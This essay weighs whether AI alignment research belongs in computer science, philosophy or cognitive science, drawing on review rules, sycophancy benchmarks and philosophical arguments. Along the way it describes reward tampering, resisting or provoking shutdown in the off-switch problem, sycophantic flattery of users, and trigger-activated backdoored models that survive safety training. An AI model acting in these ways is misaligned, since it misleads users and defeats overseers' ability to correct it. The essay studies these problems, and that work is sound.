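# Which University Department Should House AI Alignment Research?

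## What alignment research covers and what a department controls

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from such systems, which also covers deliberate misuse. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

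Alignment research draws on computer science, philosophy and cognitive science (the joint study of mind and intelligence by psychology, AI, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology). Universities usually have no alignment department, so one that wants to hire or teach in the field must choose an existing department, whose professors will judge the quality of the work.

### Four kinds of problem

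Alignment researchers study how to train and test AI systems, how to understand what goes on inside them, what goals they should have, and how well people can judge them.

Developers make a general-purpose text assistant by starting with a model that performs badly and giving it vast amounts of feedback on whether its outputs help. Its performance improves, or seems to. But the feedback only approximates what people want, and Burden argues that a sufficiently advanced system would earn higher scores by tampering with the scoring than by doing the job. The outer alignment problem is to find a training set-up that rewards the right behaviour. Alignment research also covers testing. For *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an early benchmark, Jan Leike and colleagues built tiny grid-shaped environments in which an agent could, for instance, game its reward or cause damage on the way to its goal. The leading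 algorithms of the time did very poorly, even though the environments were simple.

Even with a sound training signal, an AI system might learn an unrelated goal that good behaviour happens to serve during training, then pursue that goal once it is in use. This is the inner alignment problem. One response is interpretability, which tries to work out in detail how a neural network produces its outputs. Chris Olah and colleagues studied the connections between individual artificial neurons and found recognisable parts, such as detectors for curves and for dogs' heads.

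The question of what AI systems should aim for predates current systems. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent writer, proposed that a powerful system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes converge. He did not settle how much convergence is enough. Some work on aims is mathematical. Nate Soares and colleagues considered a system with an off switch and asked how much utility its designers should attach to letting people press it. If the utility is too low, the system has reason to resist. If it is too high, the system has reason to provoke people into pressing the switch. If it makes the system exactly indifferent, the system does best by taking large risks and forcing a shutdown whenever one turns out badly. None of these settings yields a system that its overseers can easily correct.

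Other research concerns the overseers, who can correct only the errors they recognise. Two proposed methods aim to help them judge harder work. In iterated amplification, researchers split a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check, train a system on each piece and combine the results. In debate, two language models argue against each other and a person picks the winner. Amplification assumes that people can check the pieces, and debate assumes that hearing both sides lets a person judge an answer they could not have judged alone. Both assumptions are about human abilities. In 2023 Burden counted both methods as less well verified than most machine-learning techniques.

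The boundaries between areas of alignment research are loose. Debate is a way to train a model, but it also depends on people judging the arguments well, so a machine-learning reviewer and a psychologist could ask for quite different evidence from the same paper on it.

Sycophancy is a smaller and more familiar example of the overlap. A developer asks people to rate a chat model's answers, then trains the model toward the answers that score well. The raters often have no independent way to check the answers. If they give higher marks to answers that agree with them, flatter them or sound confident, training rewards those qualities whether or not the answers are true. The model might then praise a business plan with a fatal error because the user mentioned how proud he was of it. As Burden explains in general terms, training on approval can reward a system for making people think its output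 is good when it is not. This can happen even if the code works correctly, because the score measures what raters like, while the developer wants true answers. Computer scientists, philosophers and cognitive scientists each study a different part of this problem.

### From independent writers to machine learning

Alignment reached computer science departments late. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and the subject remained speculative for decades. Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit outside any university, in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both men relied on argument and tools from decision theory, and treated an advanced AI as an ideal agent that maximises some quantity.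 From 2012 onward, deep learning gave researchers systems they could experiment on, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped attract money and talent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says in the same article that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

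According to a forum post, *The role of academia in AI safety*, the first safety researchers kept to independent centres because they thought academia was not ready to build the field. Companies and nonprofits now do a growing share of the work because they have more computing power and move faster. A university that enters the field today must therefore compete with them for researchers, and its main advantage over a nonprofit is that it can offer a permanent position.

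### What a department controls

Universities fill such posts through departments. A department teaches a subject, grants degrees in it and employs the professors who teach it. Its central asset is the faculty line, a permanently funded professorial post. A dean usually decides how many lines a department gets, and its professors choose who fills them, with the dean's approval. They also vote on tenure, the permanent appointment that a professor may receive after a probationary period and a review of their record. Committees from across the university then make their own recommendations, so the department's vote is seldom final, but it comes first and is the only one cast by specialists in the subject. A professor's home department is the one that holds the post and takes these votes.

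Control over students matters nearly as much. Professors in a department typically choose its doctoral students, and therefore who will be qualified for the next generation of posts. They also set the courses that students must pass. In *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos* and the chapter that follows it, Jacobs (2021) quotes a University of California report which says that universities have handed courses and curriculum to departments, resulting in "extreme decentralization". The report adds that departments have a motive to offer general courses to students from outside the department, because these increase enrolment, but rarely have a motive to develop interdisciplinary ones.

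Enrolments support the teaching budget. Jerry Jacobs, a sociologist, points out that hiring decisions depend in part on student numbers, and that prestige does not make up for low enrolment. Physics is among the most respected subjects, but it has few majors, and many American colleges no longer have a separate physics department.

An institute is a research unit that cuts across departments and usually has no faculty lines or degrees of its own. Institutes are easy to start and convenient for holding outside grants, and at large research universities they often outnumber departments. But Jacobs warns that "without a department, there is no hiring, no stable employment". His example is translational science, which turns basic biomedical research into treatments. When he wrote, the field had its own journals and societies, and the University of Pennsylvania was opening an institute for it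 with more than 800 investigators in a $370 million complex. Yet the field had no departments, doctoral programmes or undergraduate degree. A university could build an alignment institute on that scale and still leave every tenure decision about its members to their home departments.

A degree programme is a set course of study leading to a degree, run by one department or several together. Unlike an institute, it has students and requirements. A shared programme often has no faculty positions of its own and has to borrow teachers from departments that also need them for their own courses.

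### Why departments last

Stephen Turner, a philosopher and social theorist whom Jacobs quotes at length, uses the job market to explain why universities keep departments despite how confining they are. He argues that a field becomes a discipline when it has an internal labour market, meaning that departments in the field normally hire people with doctorates in it. Turner calls disciplines cartels because they organise the training and employment of their own students by shutting out applicants who trained elsewhere. But he grants that the arrangement is useful, because people with the same basic training can judge one another's work and the rigour of a training programme. Interdisciplinary programmes lack such a market, which Turner thinks explains why they so often fail.

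A chair who needed someone to teach operating systems or the history of ethics would doubt whether a doctorate in alignment was adequate preparation. A similar objection was raised in 2009, when the religion scholar Mark Taylor proposed replacing departments with programmes built around problems, such as "Body" or "Water". A critic quoted in Crooked Timber's *department and punish* (2009) asked how anyone hiring a teacher for introductory sociology could tell whether a graduate in "Water" could do the job, or convince an accrediting agency of it. *department and punish* also describes Taylor's plan as unworkable, but points out that a university could break up its departments without doing away with disciplines.

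An article in Harvard Magazine traces the monopoly to an earlier step, which it calls "the production of the producers". Law schools urge applicants to study something other than law as undergraduates. They say this makes applicants well-rounded, but it also means that only lawyers train lawyers.

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that disciplines organise both the national job market for professors and each campus, above all through undergraduate majors. A seminar blog's summary of his chapter, *Andrew Abbott, "The Context of Disciplines"* (2014), calls this "dual institutionalization", and *The Market Model and the Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* (Brint, Proctor and colleagues, 2012) cites Abbott for the same point. A single university that abolished its philosophy department would still have to hire from, and send its graduates into, a country full of philosophy departments.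 Louis Menand traces the modern department, the national professional association and the expectation that professors hold doctorates to the same few decades around 1900. Abbott also thinks that problem-centred units have a built-in weakness, because problems have life cycles and a discipline is larger than any one problem. That is a serious worry for a department of alignment, because the field's central questions have already changed once, when deep learning arrived.

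Jacobs accepts much of Turner's account but objects to the word "cartel". He argues that a field could not survive only by excluding outsiders. Its members must keep attracting students, persuade deans to keep investing, and hold the respect of colleagues in other fields who sit on tenure committees. To win a place on most campuses, a field has to claim broad territory, which brings in specialties that compete with one another. Fields also cannot enforce their boundaries. When economists began to write about the family, sociologists could not stop them and had to argue for their own approach instead. *Re-appraising disciplines* (Albert, Vuolanto and Laberge, 2022) also disputes the common charge that disciplines are isolated from one another.

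The psychologist Donald Campbell made an older version of this charge in 1969, and it fits alignment rather well. He argued that scholars crowd toward the centre of their disciplines, where the rewards are, and leave the spaces between disciplines empty. Jacobs thinks the facts favour the opposite view, that several disciplines will study any important topic. His example is education, which psychologists, economists, sociologists and political scientists all study. The history of alignment partly supports both views. Academics mostly left it alone for more than a decade, as Campbell would have predicted, and then students and money arrived and computer scientists moved in. Departments do respond, as Jacobs argues, but the response can come late, and it can favour whichever department is quickest.

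Brint and colleagues coded the catalogues of 286 American four-year colleges and universities and compared the spread of academic fields between 1980 and 2000 with several market signals. Fields spread where students were taking more degrees in them and, in the 1990s (the only decade with donor data), where donors were giving. Graduates' salaries and federal research priorities mattered comparatively little. The sample does not represent all American colleges, and the direction of causation is uncertain because a college can create demand for a subject by offering it. Still, the findings support Jacobs's emphasis on enrolment.

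By those two measures, alignment looks promising but uneven. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. It also reports that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Transformer's own main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. But the MATS figure doesn't count undergraduate majors, and a department needs majors to keep its faculty positions year after year.

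For now, the nearest parallel to alignment research is probably demography. It has a scholarly association, respected journals and regular conferences, but according to Jacobs it has no stand-alone departments and no undergraduate degree. A new demographer who wants an academic post must therefore persuade a sociology, economics or anthropology department to hire them. The possible hosts for alignment differ a good deal in size. Jacobs counted 1,389 American schools that offered a bachelor's degree in psychology in 2009, 879 in philosophy and 601 in computer science. The computer science figure is probably too low, because he was counting liberal arts fields and many universities teach computing in their engineering schools. His table does not include cognitive science.

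## Computer science as the home: methods and accepted problems

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and these papers count heavily in tenure cases. A professor who works on alignment in a computer science department therefore needs problems that conference reviewers will accept. Reviewers have become more open to papers on alignment and the social effects of AI, but their criteria still favour problems that researchers can measure on existing systems.

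### How a paper gets through review

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest machine learning conferences. For its main track, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to upload an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text and complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. Authors can add supplementary material, but reviewers do not have to read it. The organisers can reject a paper that breaks the formatting rules without considering its merits.

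Authors must also choose one of five contribution types, which they cannot change later. The organisers expect most papers to be "general". The other types cover theory, real-world applications, negative results and ideas too large to test in a single paper. Reviewers then bid on the papers they want to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers.

Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers judge each paper on quality, clarity, significance and originality. On quality, they ask whether the paper supports its claims, for example with theoretical analysis or experimental results. On significance, their questions include whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work did.

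Authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. They cannot revise the paper at this stage, but they can report new results. After discussing the paper with the authors, the reviewers confer privately with the area chair, the researcher who oversees the paper. Area chairs decide with more senior colleagues, and they rarely overrule reviewers who all agree.

These rules don't require a benchmark, but a numerical result helps a paper at almost every step. Suppose one paper presents a training method that halves how often a chat model agrees with users' mistakes, and another argues that some agreement is harmless because people want encouragement. Reviewers can compare the first paper's result with earlier methods and ask whether it holds for other models, which the authors may be able to test before the reply period ends. If a reviewer finds the second paper unconvincing, its authors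 can only argue further. Reviewers are also likely to bid on papers that resemble their own work, which in machine learning is mostly experimental or mathematical.

Experiments also need an existing system to run on, so alignment researchers who worry mainly about future systems far more capable than today's can test their ideas only on a stand-in. Reviewers can check what a present model did, but they have to rely on argument to decide whether the result would carry over to a much stronger one. The rules show only that there is pressure toward measured work, and acceptance rates for measured and unmeasured work would be better evidence of how strong that pressure is.

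Conference organisers have tried to accommodate other kinds of work. NeurIPS (2026) introduced its contribution types to encourage a wider variety of papers. Its reviewers should not penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, so a mathematical analysis of the off-switch problem could be judged on its proofs. Position papers have a separate track with its own review form. ECCV, a computer vision conference, also tells reviewers to judge papers by type. But NeurIPS requires high significance and originality for ideas too large to test in one paper, and it still expects strong support for them. An early, speculative idea about alignment would be unlikely to meet that standard.

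The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has created a conference track for alignment. Its call for papers for the January 2026 conference invited work on governance, superintelligence and public participation as well as on more technical topics (AAAI, 2025). Reviewers used four criteria: relevance to alignment, engagement with earlier alignment research, novelty, and quality of evaluation. For the last, they judged whether the authors had evaluated their method or approach "sufficiently to prove its utility". A paper proposing regulation of AI companies is eligible, but that criterion may be much harder for it to meet than for a paper on a new training method.

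The timetable also suits a finished experiment better than an argument that a referee and an author might need several long exchanges to sort out. Full papers for the AAAI track were due on 1 August 2025, and the first rejections went out on 12 September. Authors whose papers passed that round had one week in October to respond to reviews, and they learned the final decision on 8 November.

### A computer science study of sycophancy

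Research on sycophancy shows how a broad problem becomes a conference-style experiment. In *SWAY*, a preprint from Johns Hopkins University, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested whether models change their answers when a user states an opinion without giving a reason.

The researchers drew 500 items from each of three collections. The first consists of Reddit posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong in a dispute. The second contains pairs of machine-written answers to the same question, and the task is to pick the better one. The third contains contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. The researchers chose these collections because none has an agreed set of right answers.

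The researchers added a sentence favouring one answer to each item, then made a second version favouring the opposite answer. For the yes-or-no questions, one pair was "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case." They varied the sentence's grammar and how certain the user sounded, but never added facts or arguments. Only the user's stated opinion could therefore explain a change in the model's answer between the two versions.

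Their score compares how often a model gives a chosen answer, say "yes", under the two versions:

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user leans yes}) + \tau}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user leans no}) + \tau}$$

The constant τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. If a model answers "yes" to 60% of questions when the user leans toward yes and to 30% when the user leans toward no, the ratio is two and S is about 0.3. A score of zero means the user's opinion made no difference overall, and a negative score means the model tended to contradict the user.

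The researchers tested six models from Meta, Anthropic, Mistral and Google, and most scores were positive. On the Reddit disputes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which means they blamed the writer about 1.3 and 3.3 times as often when the added sentence blamed the writer. Scores generally rose with the user's certainty, and instructions to "consider" that an answer was certainly right had the strongest effect. In one such condition, Mistral's score reached 5.97 when it compared pairs of answers. The choice of τ caps the score at about 6, so the model must have almost always followed the user.

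Bhalla and Gligorić then tried two ways to lower the score on the yes-or-no questions. First, they told the models not to be sycophantic, which worked poorly and made Meta's Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. They then gave each model ten worked examples of a five-step procedure in which it considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. When the user sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Google's Gemma 3 still scored 0.37 in that condition, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users, contradicted them even more.

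Success therefore meant a score close to zero. A model could also reach zero by giving the same answer every time, so the researchers checked that the answers remained mixed. They also found that Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence for or against a claim. These checks make the result much more convincing, and a reviewer could ask for them on another model.

Two other papers follow the same pattern. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used 300 questions in which the user states an opinion, each shown with its two possible answers in both orders. The researchers measured how much more likely a model was to give the answer that matched the user's opinion than the other one. They then adjusted the model's internal activity and counted a fall in that gap as success. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a method for finding the neurons most involved in sycophancy and retraining only those.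 The researchers measured success by performance on sycophancy benchmarks.

The SWAY score is precise, but it covers only part of what people mean by sycophancy. A model that praised every business plan, regardless of what the plan's owner thought of it, would score zero. Bhalla and Gligorić also acknowledge that they did not study whether users would regard the behaviour they measured as sycophantic. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, 2025), a workshop review, criticises the field as a whole for not having evaluated human perception, even though sycophancy is about how people experience an answer.

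Computer scientists have since broadened the concept of sycophancy. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the image that users want to have of themselves. This definition covers flattery even where the user has stated no opinion and no correct answer exists. They turned an idea from the study of human conversation into a benchmark and tested 11 models on it. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations accepted the paper, which paired this much broader concept with a way to measure it.

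### Who writes about social questions

Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) found in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* that computer scientists now produce most of the work on social and ethical subjects, at least in technical AI research. This suggests that conference review does not keep them away from such subjects altogether. If it did, other departments would have a strong claim to alignment.

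The researchers collected 101,919 papers posted between 2014 and 2024 on arXiv, the main repository for computer science papers. The papers came from its sections on artificial intelligence, computer vision, language processing, and computers and society. The researchers looked up every author's earlier publications and sorted those publications into three groups: computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities. Authors with at least 90% of their publications in one group received that group's label. All other authors received a double label for their two most frequent groups.

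A team counted as computer-science-only if no author had a label from another group. The other teams had at least one author with a label in the social sciences or humanities, at least one author with a label in the natural sciences or medicine, or both.

Two assistants labelled about 1,000 sentences by whether they expressed an ethical value or a concern about society. The researchers trained a classifier on these sentences and applied it to the abstracts, introductions and conclusions they could extract from the papers. They also used a language model to identify each paper's main research question, and the classifier to determine whether that question was societal. Fairness, privacy, safety, healthcare, misinformation and the environment all counted as societal.

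Teams with social scientists or humanists, but no natural scientists, asked a societal question in 35% of their papers, compared with 8% for teams of only computer scientists. On average, 20.9% of the sentences in the first group's papers were societal, compared with 7.8% in the second group's. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for year, subfield, team size and paper length.

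But the share of all societal sentences written by computer-science-only teams rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024. The share from teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, and their share of papers with societal questions fell from 28.5% to 5.8%. Computer-science-only teams did not become a larger part of the field, and the overall level of societal content showed no clear trend, so their papers must have become more societal on average. They also wrote most of the papers that scored highly on particular topics, including gender and race.

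The paper contradicts itself on which kind of team is most common. In the text, interdisciplinary teams make up about 75% of the total, but a figure caption describes computer-science-only teams as the majority. The other results fit the caption better. If computer-science-only teams had written a quarter of the papers, then at their average of 7.8% they would have written only about 17% of all societal sentences, assuming papers of similar length. With three-quarters of the papers, they would have written between 53% and 65%, which is much closer to the reported figures.

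Markus and colleagues suggest several explanations for the shift. Conferences have introduced impact statements and workshops on social issues, and general-purpose language models have made it easier to work on practical problems. A third explanation, which would change what the result means, is that some researchers who combine computing with social science may count as computer scientists because of where they have published. The study inferred disciplines from past publications, not departments, so the computer science group could include a sociologist in a sociology department who publishes mainly on computing and exclude a philosopher hired by a computer science department.

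The study also covers much more than alignment. A paper on reading medical scans can count as societal, and the classifier records whether a concern is present, not how well the paper deals with it. The results are good evidence that computer scientists choose social subjects more often than they used to, but weaker evidence that reviewers now accept new kinds of argument about those subjects.

### Separate communities within computer science

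Alignment papers at the same conference may still come from groups that rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the gap between two of these groups in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They use "safety" for work on robustness, control and the risks of advanced AI, and "ethics" for work on fairness, accountability and the harms of systems already in use.

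The researchers started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that did not belong. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, and 609 contained both. The researchers then labeled each author based on the keywords in all of that author's papers.

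Roytburg and Miller found evidence of a real division between safety and ethics research. Of the co-authorships they studied, 83.1% fell within safety or within ethics. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

Contact between the two communities appears to depend on a few people, but much of this dependence seems to come from how co-authorship works in the field, where a small number of researchers write with a great many others. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and random labels produced almost the same figure, 52.9%.

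Keywords show only which terms a paper uses, and two researchers can mean different things by the same term or study the same problem under different names. The network also leaves out anyone with only one paper in the sample. Among the 4,564 authors who remained, 51% had used keywords from both lists, so a large part of the core community does not belong clearly to either side.

The sample includes specialist conferences on ethics and fairness but no journals, so it omits philosophers who write about the values AI systems should have and publish only in philosophy journals. The study cannot show how separate philosophers are from computer scientists, or whether researchers' departments cause the division. It does suggest that a safety researcher and an ethics researcher hired into the same computer science department might never write a paper together.

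The division also affects who should review alignment papers. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that researchers use "AI alignment" for three goals that can conflict. Some want systems to reliably do what their developers intend. Others want systems that do not create or worsen harmful social trends. A third group wants to prevent advanced systems from pursuing their own goals and escaping human control.

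Progress toward one goal can make another harder to reach. A model that makes fewer factual errors is more reliable and may spread less misinformation, but researchers who fear an AI takeover may object to any method that makes models more capable without added safeguards. Similarly, better access to established facts might make a model less sycophantic by helping it resist a user's false belief, but it might also make the model more aware of its own situation and better able to deceive its overseers.

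Jha, Svarc and Bagiński therefore propose that major conferences divide alignment submissions by subarea and choose a pool of reviewers for each. A paper on demographic bias would go to people who study social harms, and one on deceptive models to people who study loss of control. They also ask researchers to state which system they want to align and with what. They are cautious about the proposal because their three goals do not cover every view of alignment and a conference could turn a rough classification into a fixed one.

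In support, they cite the finding by Roytburg and Miller, which they describe as a pattern in citations, but Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorships and deliberately left citations out. This matters because people who never write together may still read and understand one another's work. Roytburg and Miller also drew the opposite practical conclusion and recommended mixed review panels.

Both proposals have drawbacks. With separate pools, authors would be more likely to get reviewers who know the relevant methods and earlier work, but each community would decide by itself what counts as good research, and papers that cross the boundary might not fit either pool. Mixed panels would expose authors to objections from outside their community, some from reviewers who do not think the problem is worth studying. A panel of mostly specialists and one outsider would probably avoid the worst of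 these problems, though neither paper tests any arrangement.

### Is computer science the right home?

Computer science departments have equipment and engineering skill, which matter more for some studies than for others. Bhalla and Gligorić obtained one-word answers from the models through a commercial service. A psychologist or philosopher with some programming knowledge and a modest budget could have done the same. The experiments in *Playing Devil's Advocate* involved altering the internal activity of models with about 30 billion parameters, which required specialised processors. A department that hires people for interpretability or training research needs the hardware and colleagues who can tell whether a result comes from a real effect or a mistake in the code.

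A computer science department cannot guarantee access to the most capable models. Researchers can examine or change a model's internal workings only if they have its weights, the numbers set during training. The two models in *Playing Devil's Advocate* have publicly available weights. Bhalla and Gligorić could query Claude Opus 4.6 but not examine its internal workings. Computer scientists at a university face the same barrier as philosophers, although the computer scientists probably know more people at the companies that could grant access.

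Computer science's norms are also widening, which is another point in its favour. AAAI (2025) devoted a separate issue of its conference proceedings to alignment, and teams made up only of computer scientists now cover a broad range of social subjects. Some of this change may be superficial. Markus and colleagues cite earlier findings that many researchers treated impact statements as a formality, left them out where they could, or described only the benefits of their work. But a formality doesn't easily explain why so many more papers now take a social problem as their main question.

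Critics of housing alignment research in computer science say that the field neglects questions that have no metric. In *an alignment journal features and policies*, the founders of a planned journal called *Alignment* describe existing academic venues as slow, opaque and myopic. They want their journal to favour scientific and conceptual understanding over higher benchmark scores. They have an obvious interest in criticising the alternatives, but the review rules and the sycophancy studies lend their complaint some support.

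The complaint is more plausible as a claim about evidence than as a claim that computer scientists ignore values or society, which is too strong. Reviewers will accept a paper on almost any subject if it includes a convincing measurement or proof, but they have fewer ways to reward a paper that clarifies what researchers ought to measure. The results from Markus and colleagues do not settle this point, because a benchmark for gender bias and an essay on what fairness requires would both count as societal.

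The SWAY score depends on a judgement about how far a user's opinion should move a model. Bhalla and Gligorić treat zero as the ideal because the user's added sentence contains no facts or arguments. In ordinary conversation, though, a confident opinion can be a reason to reconsider if the speaker is likely to know. A model may be wrong to give no weight to a nurse's certainty about what happened on her ward, and may be right to give none to a stranger's certainty about a disputed moral question. Experiments can measure how far a model moves in each case, but someone has to decide how far it should move before any score can count as success.

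## Philosophy as the home: methods and accepted problems

Philosophers specialise in examining assumptions like the one behind treating zero as the ideal SWAY score. Those who work on alignment mostly publish arguments about what words such as "aligned" or "helpful" should mean, and other philosophers judge whether the arguments are sound.

### What counts as a result

Philosophers count a useful distinction as a result. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide alignment into a normative problem (which values an AI system should have) and a technical one (how to make it act on them). A forum post, *Safe AI and moral AI*, calls an AI system safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and moral if, for instance, it follows a widely endorsed moral theory. A system could have either property without the other. A chess program is safe but follows no moral theory,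 and a system whose theory permitted large sacrifices for the greater good might be very dangerous. A company that has taught its model a moral code therefore still has to show that the model is safe.

A counterexample can also be a result, because one convincing case can refute a definition, whereas on a benchmark it would be one item among hundreds. Suppose someone proposes that a system is aligned if it does whatever its user wants. Critics might describe a user who wants to track a former partner's phone. A defender could add "within the law", and the critics would then look for a harmful request that is legal. Or the defender could reply that the system is aligned but not safe, and the two sides would then dispute whether "aligned" should mean so little.

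Most philosophy papers use distinctions and examples to support an argument. A reader who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Journal editors usually send the paper, without its author's name, to one or two specialists, who look for false premises and faulty inferences and check whether someone has already made the point. The reviewers often request a revision that answers their objections. They may recommend publishing a paper they think is wrong if they find it hard to say where the mistake lies.

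Philosophers continue to test arguments after publication. In a 2017 book, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argued that wellbeing researchers make claims that are both factual and evaluative. Uwe Peters objected in the journal *Inquiry*, and Dung defends a version of her view against him in *Values in science and AI alignment research*.

### Which research counts as AI safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which research belongs to AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. They point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge research, so the answer matters to a university deciding whom to hire.

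They compare three definitions. On the broadest, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A narrower definition covers only work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Another treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so a project must use engineering methods such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

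1. The best definition explains what the central examples of AI safety research have in common, and it helps to reduce harm from AI.
2. The broad definition explains this better than its rivals do.
3. A research community that followed the broad definition would reduce harm more than one that followed either rival.
4. The broad definition is therefore the best one.

The opening premise comes from conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask which meaning of a term would best serve certain purposes, rather than how people use the term now. A critic could accept the method but propose a different purpose, such as drawing talented people to a danger that most researchers ignore, and the catastrophe definition might serve that purpose better.

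To show that the broad definition explains more, Harding and Kirk-Giannini start with two kinds of work that seem unrelated. Some researchers ask whether capable agents in general would have reasons to seek power. Others build tools that detect unusual inputs to a model. Both groups want to prevent harm. The catastrophe definition would exclude much of the technical work, which concerns present systems as much as future ones. It would also separate problems that share a cause. Language models, for example, produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. The engineering definition would exclude the work on power-seeking, because engineering methods are a poor way to study it.

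To support the claim about harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second does the same but considers only catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering projects, so both pass over some work that might have prevented more harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also expect the catastrophe definition to encourage gatekeeping. Two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, and only the team that connected its results to future systems would count as doing safety research.

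They anticipate the worry that their broad community would neglect catastrophes, and reply that it would still prioritize work on catastrophes wherever that work deserved it.

The claim about harm is the weakest part of the argument. A community that always picks the most useful projects will, almost by definition, do at least as well as one with fewer projects to choose from. But real funders cannot rank projects so reliably, and a group that concentrates on one danger might notice things that generalists miss. The argument also depends on what counts as harm. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) reports that safety engineers have traditionally meant physical harm to people, property and the environment, and now face pressure to include social harms. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) finds both benefits and costs in this widening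 and takes no position on whether it is progress.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also make the factual claim that safety researchers often behave as if the field were mainly about catastrophe, and support it with quotations from researchers and organisations. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* reports a survey of published papers that suggests otherwise. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. However, the survey covered engineering journals, and some contributors may never have thought of themselves as part of the AI safety community. A philosopher can clarify what the factual claim means, but testing it requires counting papers.

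### Values inside alignment experiments

Dung discusses experiments on real AI systems and sets aside purely mathematical or conceptual work. Hardly anyone denies that values influence which topics scientists study. Dung focuses on how scientists design studies and interpret the results, and he accepts other philosophers' view that ethical and political values have a role there too. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, describes a near consensus among specialists on this view, although Hudson (2025), in *Meta-Problems for the Values in Science Thesis*, raises problems for it.

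Dung then argues that values matter more in some sciences than in others. He calls a field strongly value-laden if its central claims are "mixed" and its researchers face a high risk of errors that would do serious and immediate harm to society. "Mixed" is Alexandrova's term for factual claims that use a concept with a value judgement built in.

"Commuting lowers wellbeing" is a mixed claim, unlike "commuting lowers blood pressure", because someone has to decide what wellbeing consists of. Dung argues that "this training made the model more aligned" is mixed in the same way. His example is helpfulness, which developers usually measure by asking people to rate answers. But people may underrate how much a long, careful answer helps them, because it takes effort to read. Someone who defines helpfulness by how much an answer helps the reader, rather than by its rating, might conclude from the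 same data that models are harder to align than the ratings suggest.

The risk of error arises because alignment researchers work with unsettled methods and must decide how much evidence is enough. Dung cites an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Standard safety training sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. A team that checks a model for such triggers could stop early and risk approving a dangerous model, or keep testing and risk delaying a harmless one. The team cannot determine from the test results which mistake is worse. Companies may rely on the team's verdict when they decide whether to release the model, so Dung concludes that much of alignment research is strongly value-laden.

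The main objection is that researchers can avoid value judgements by making conditional claims, such as that if helpfulness is whatever paid raters call helpful, then a method increases helpfulness by a certain amount. Dung replies that even if this is possible in principle, alignment researchers don't do it consistently. In the experimental papers he uses as examples, no abstract identifies an assumption as ethical or makes its conclusions depend on one. One of the papers, by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, comes closer in its main text. Bai's team left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" to paid raters and acknowledged that ethical and cultural expertise would be useful, but considered the ratings good enough for technical work.

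Dung infers from this that the field manages its values badly. Researchers often leave their value assumptions unstated and have no systematic method for choosing them. They may then draw unjustified conclusions, or pass off their own views about what a chatbot should say as scientific findings. Dung has checked only a handful of papers and admits that confirming the pattern would take a comprehensive review. He also marks the manuscript as not yet peer-reviewed.

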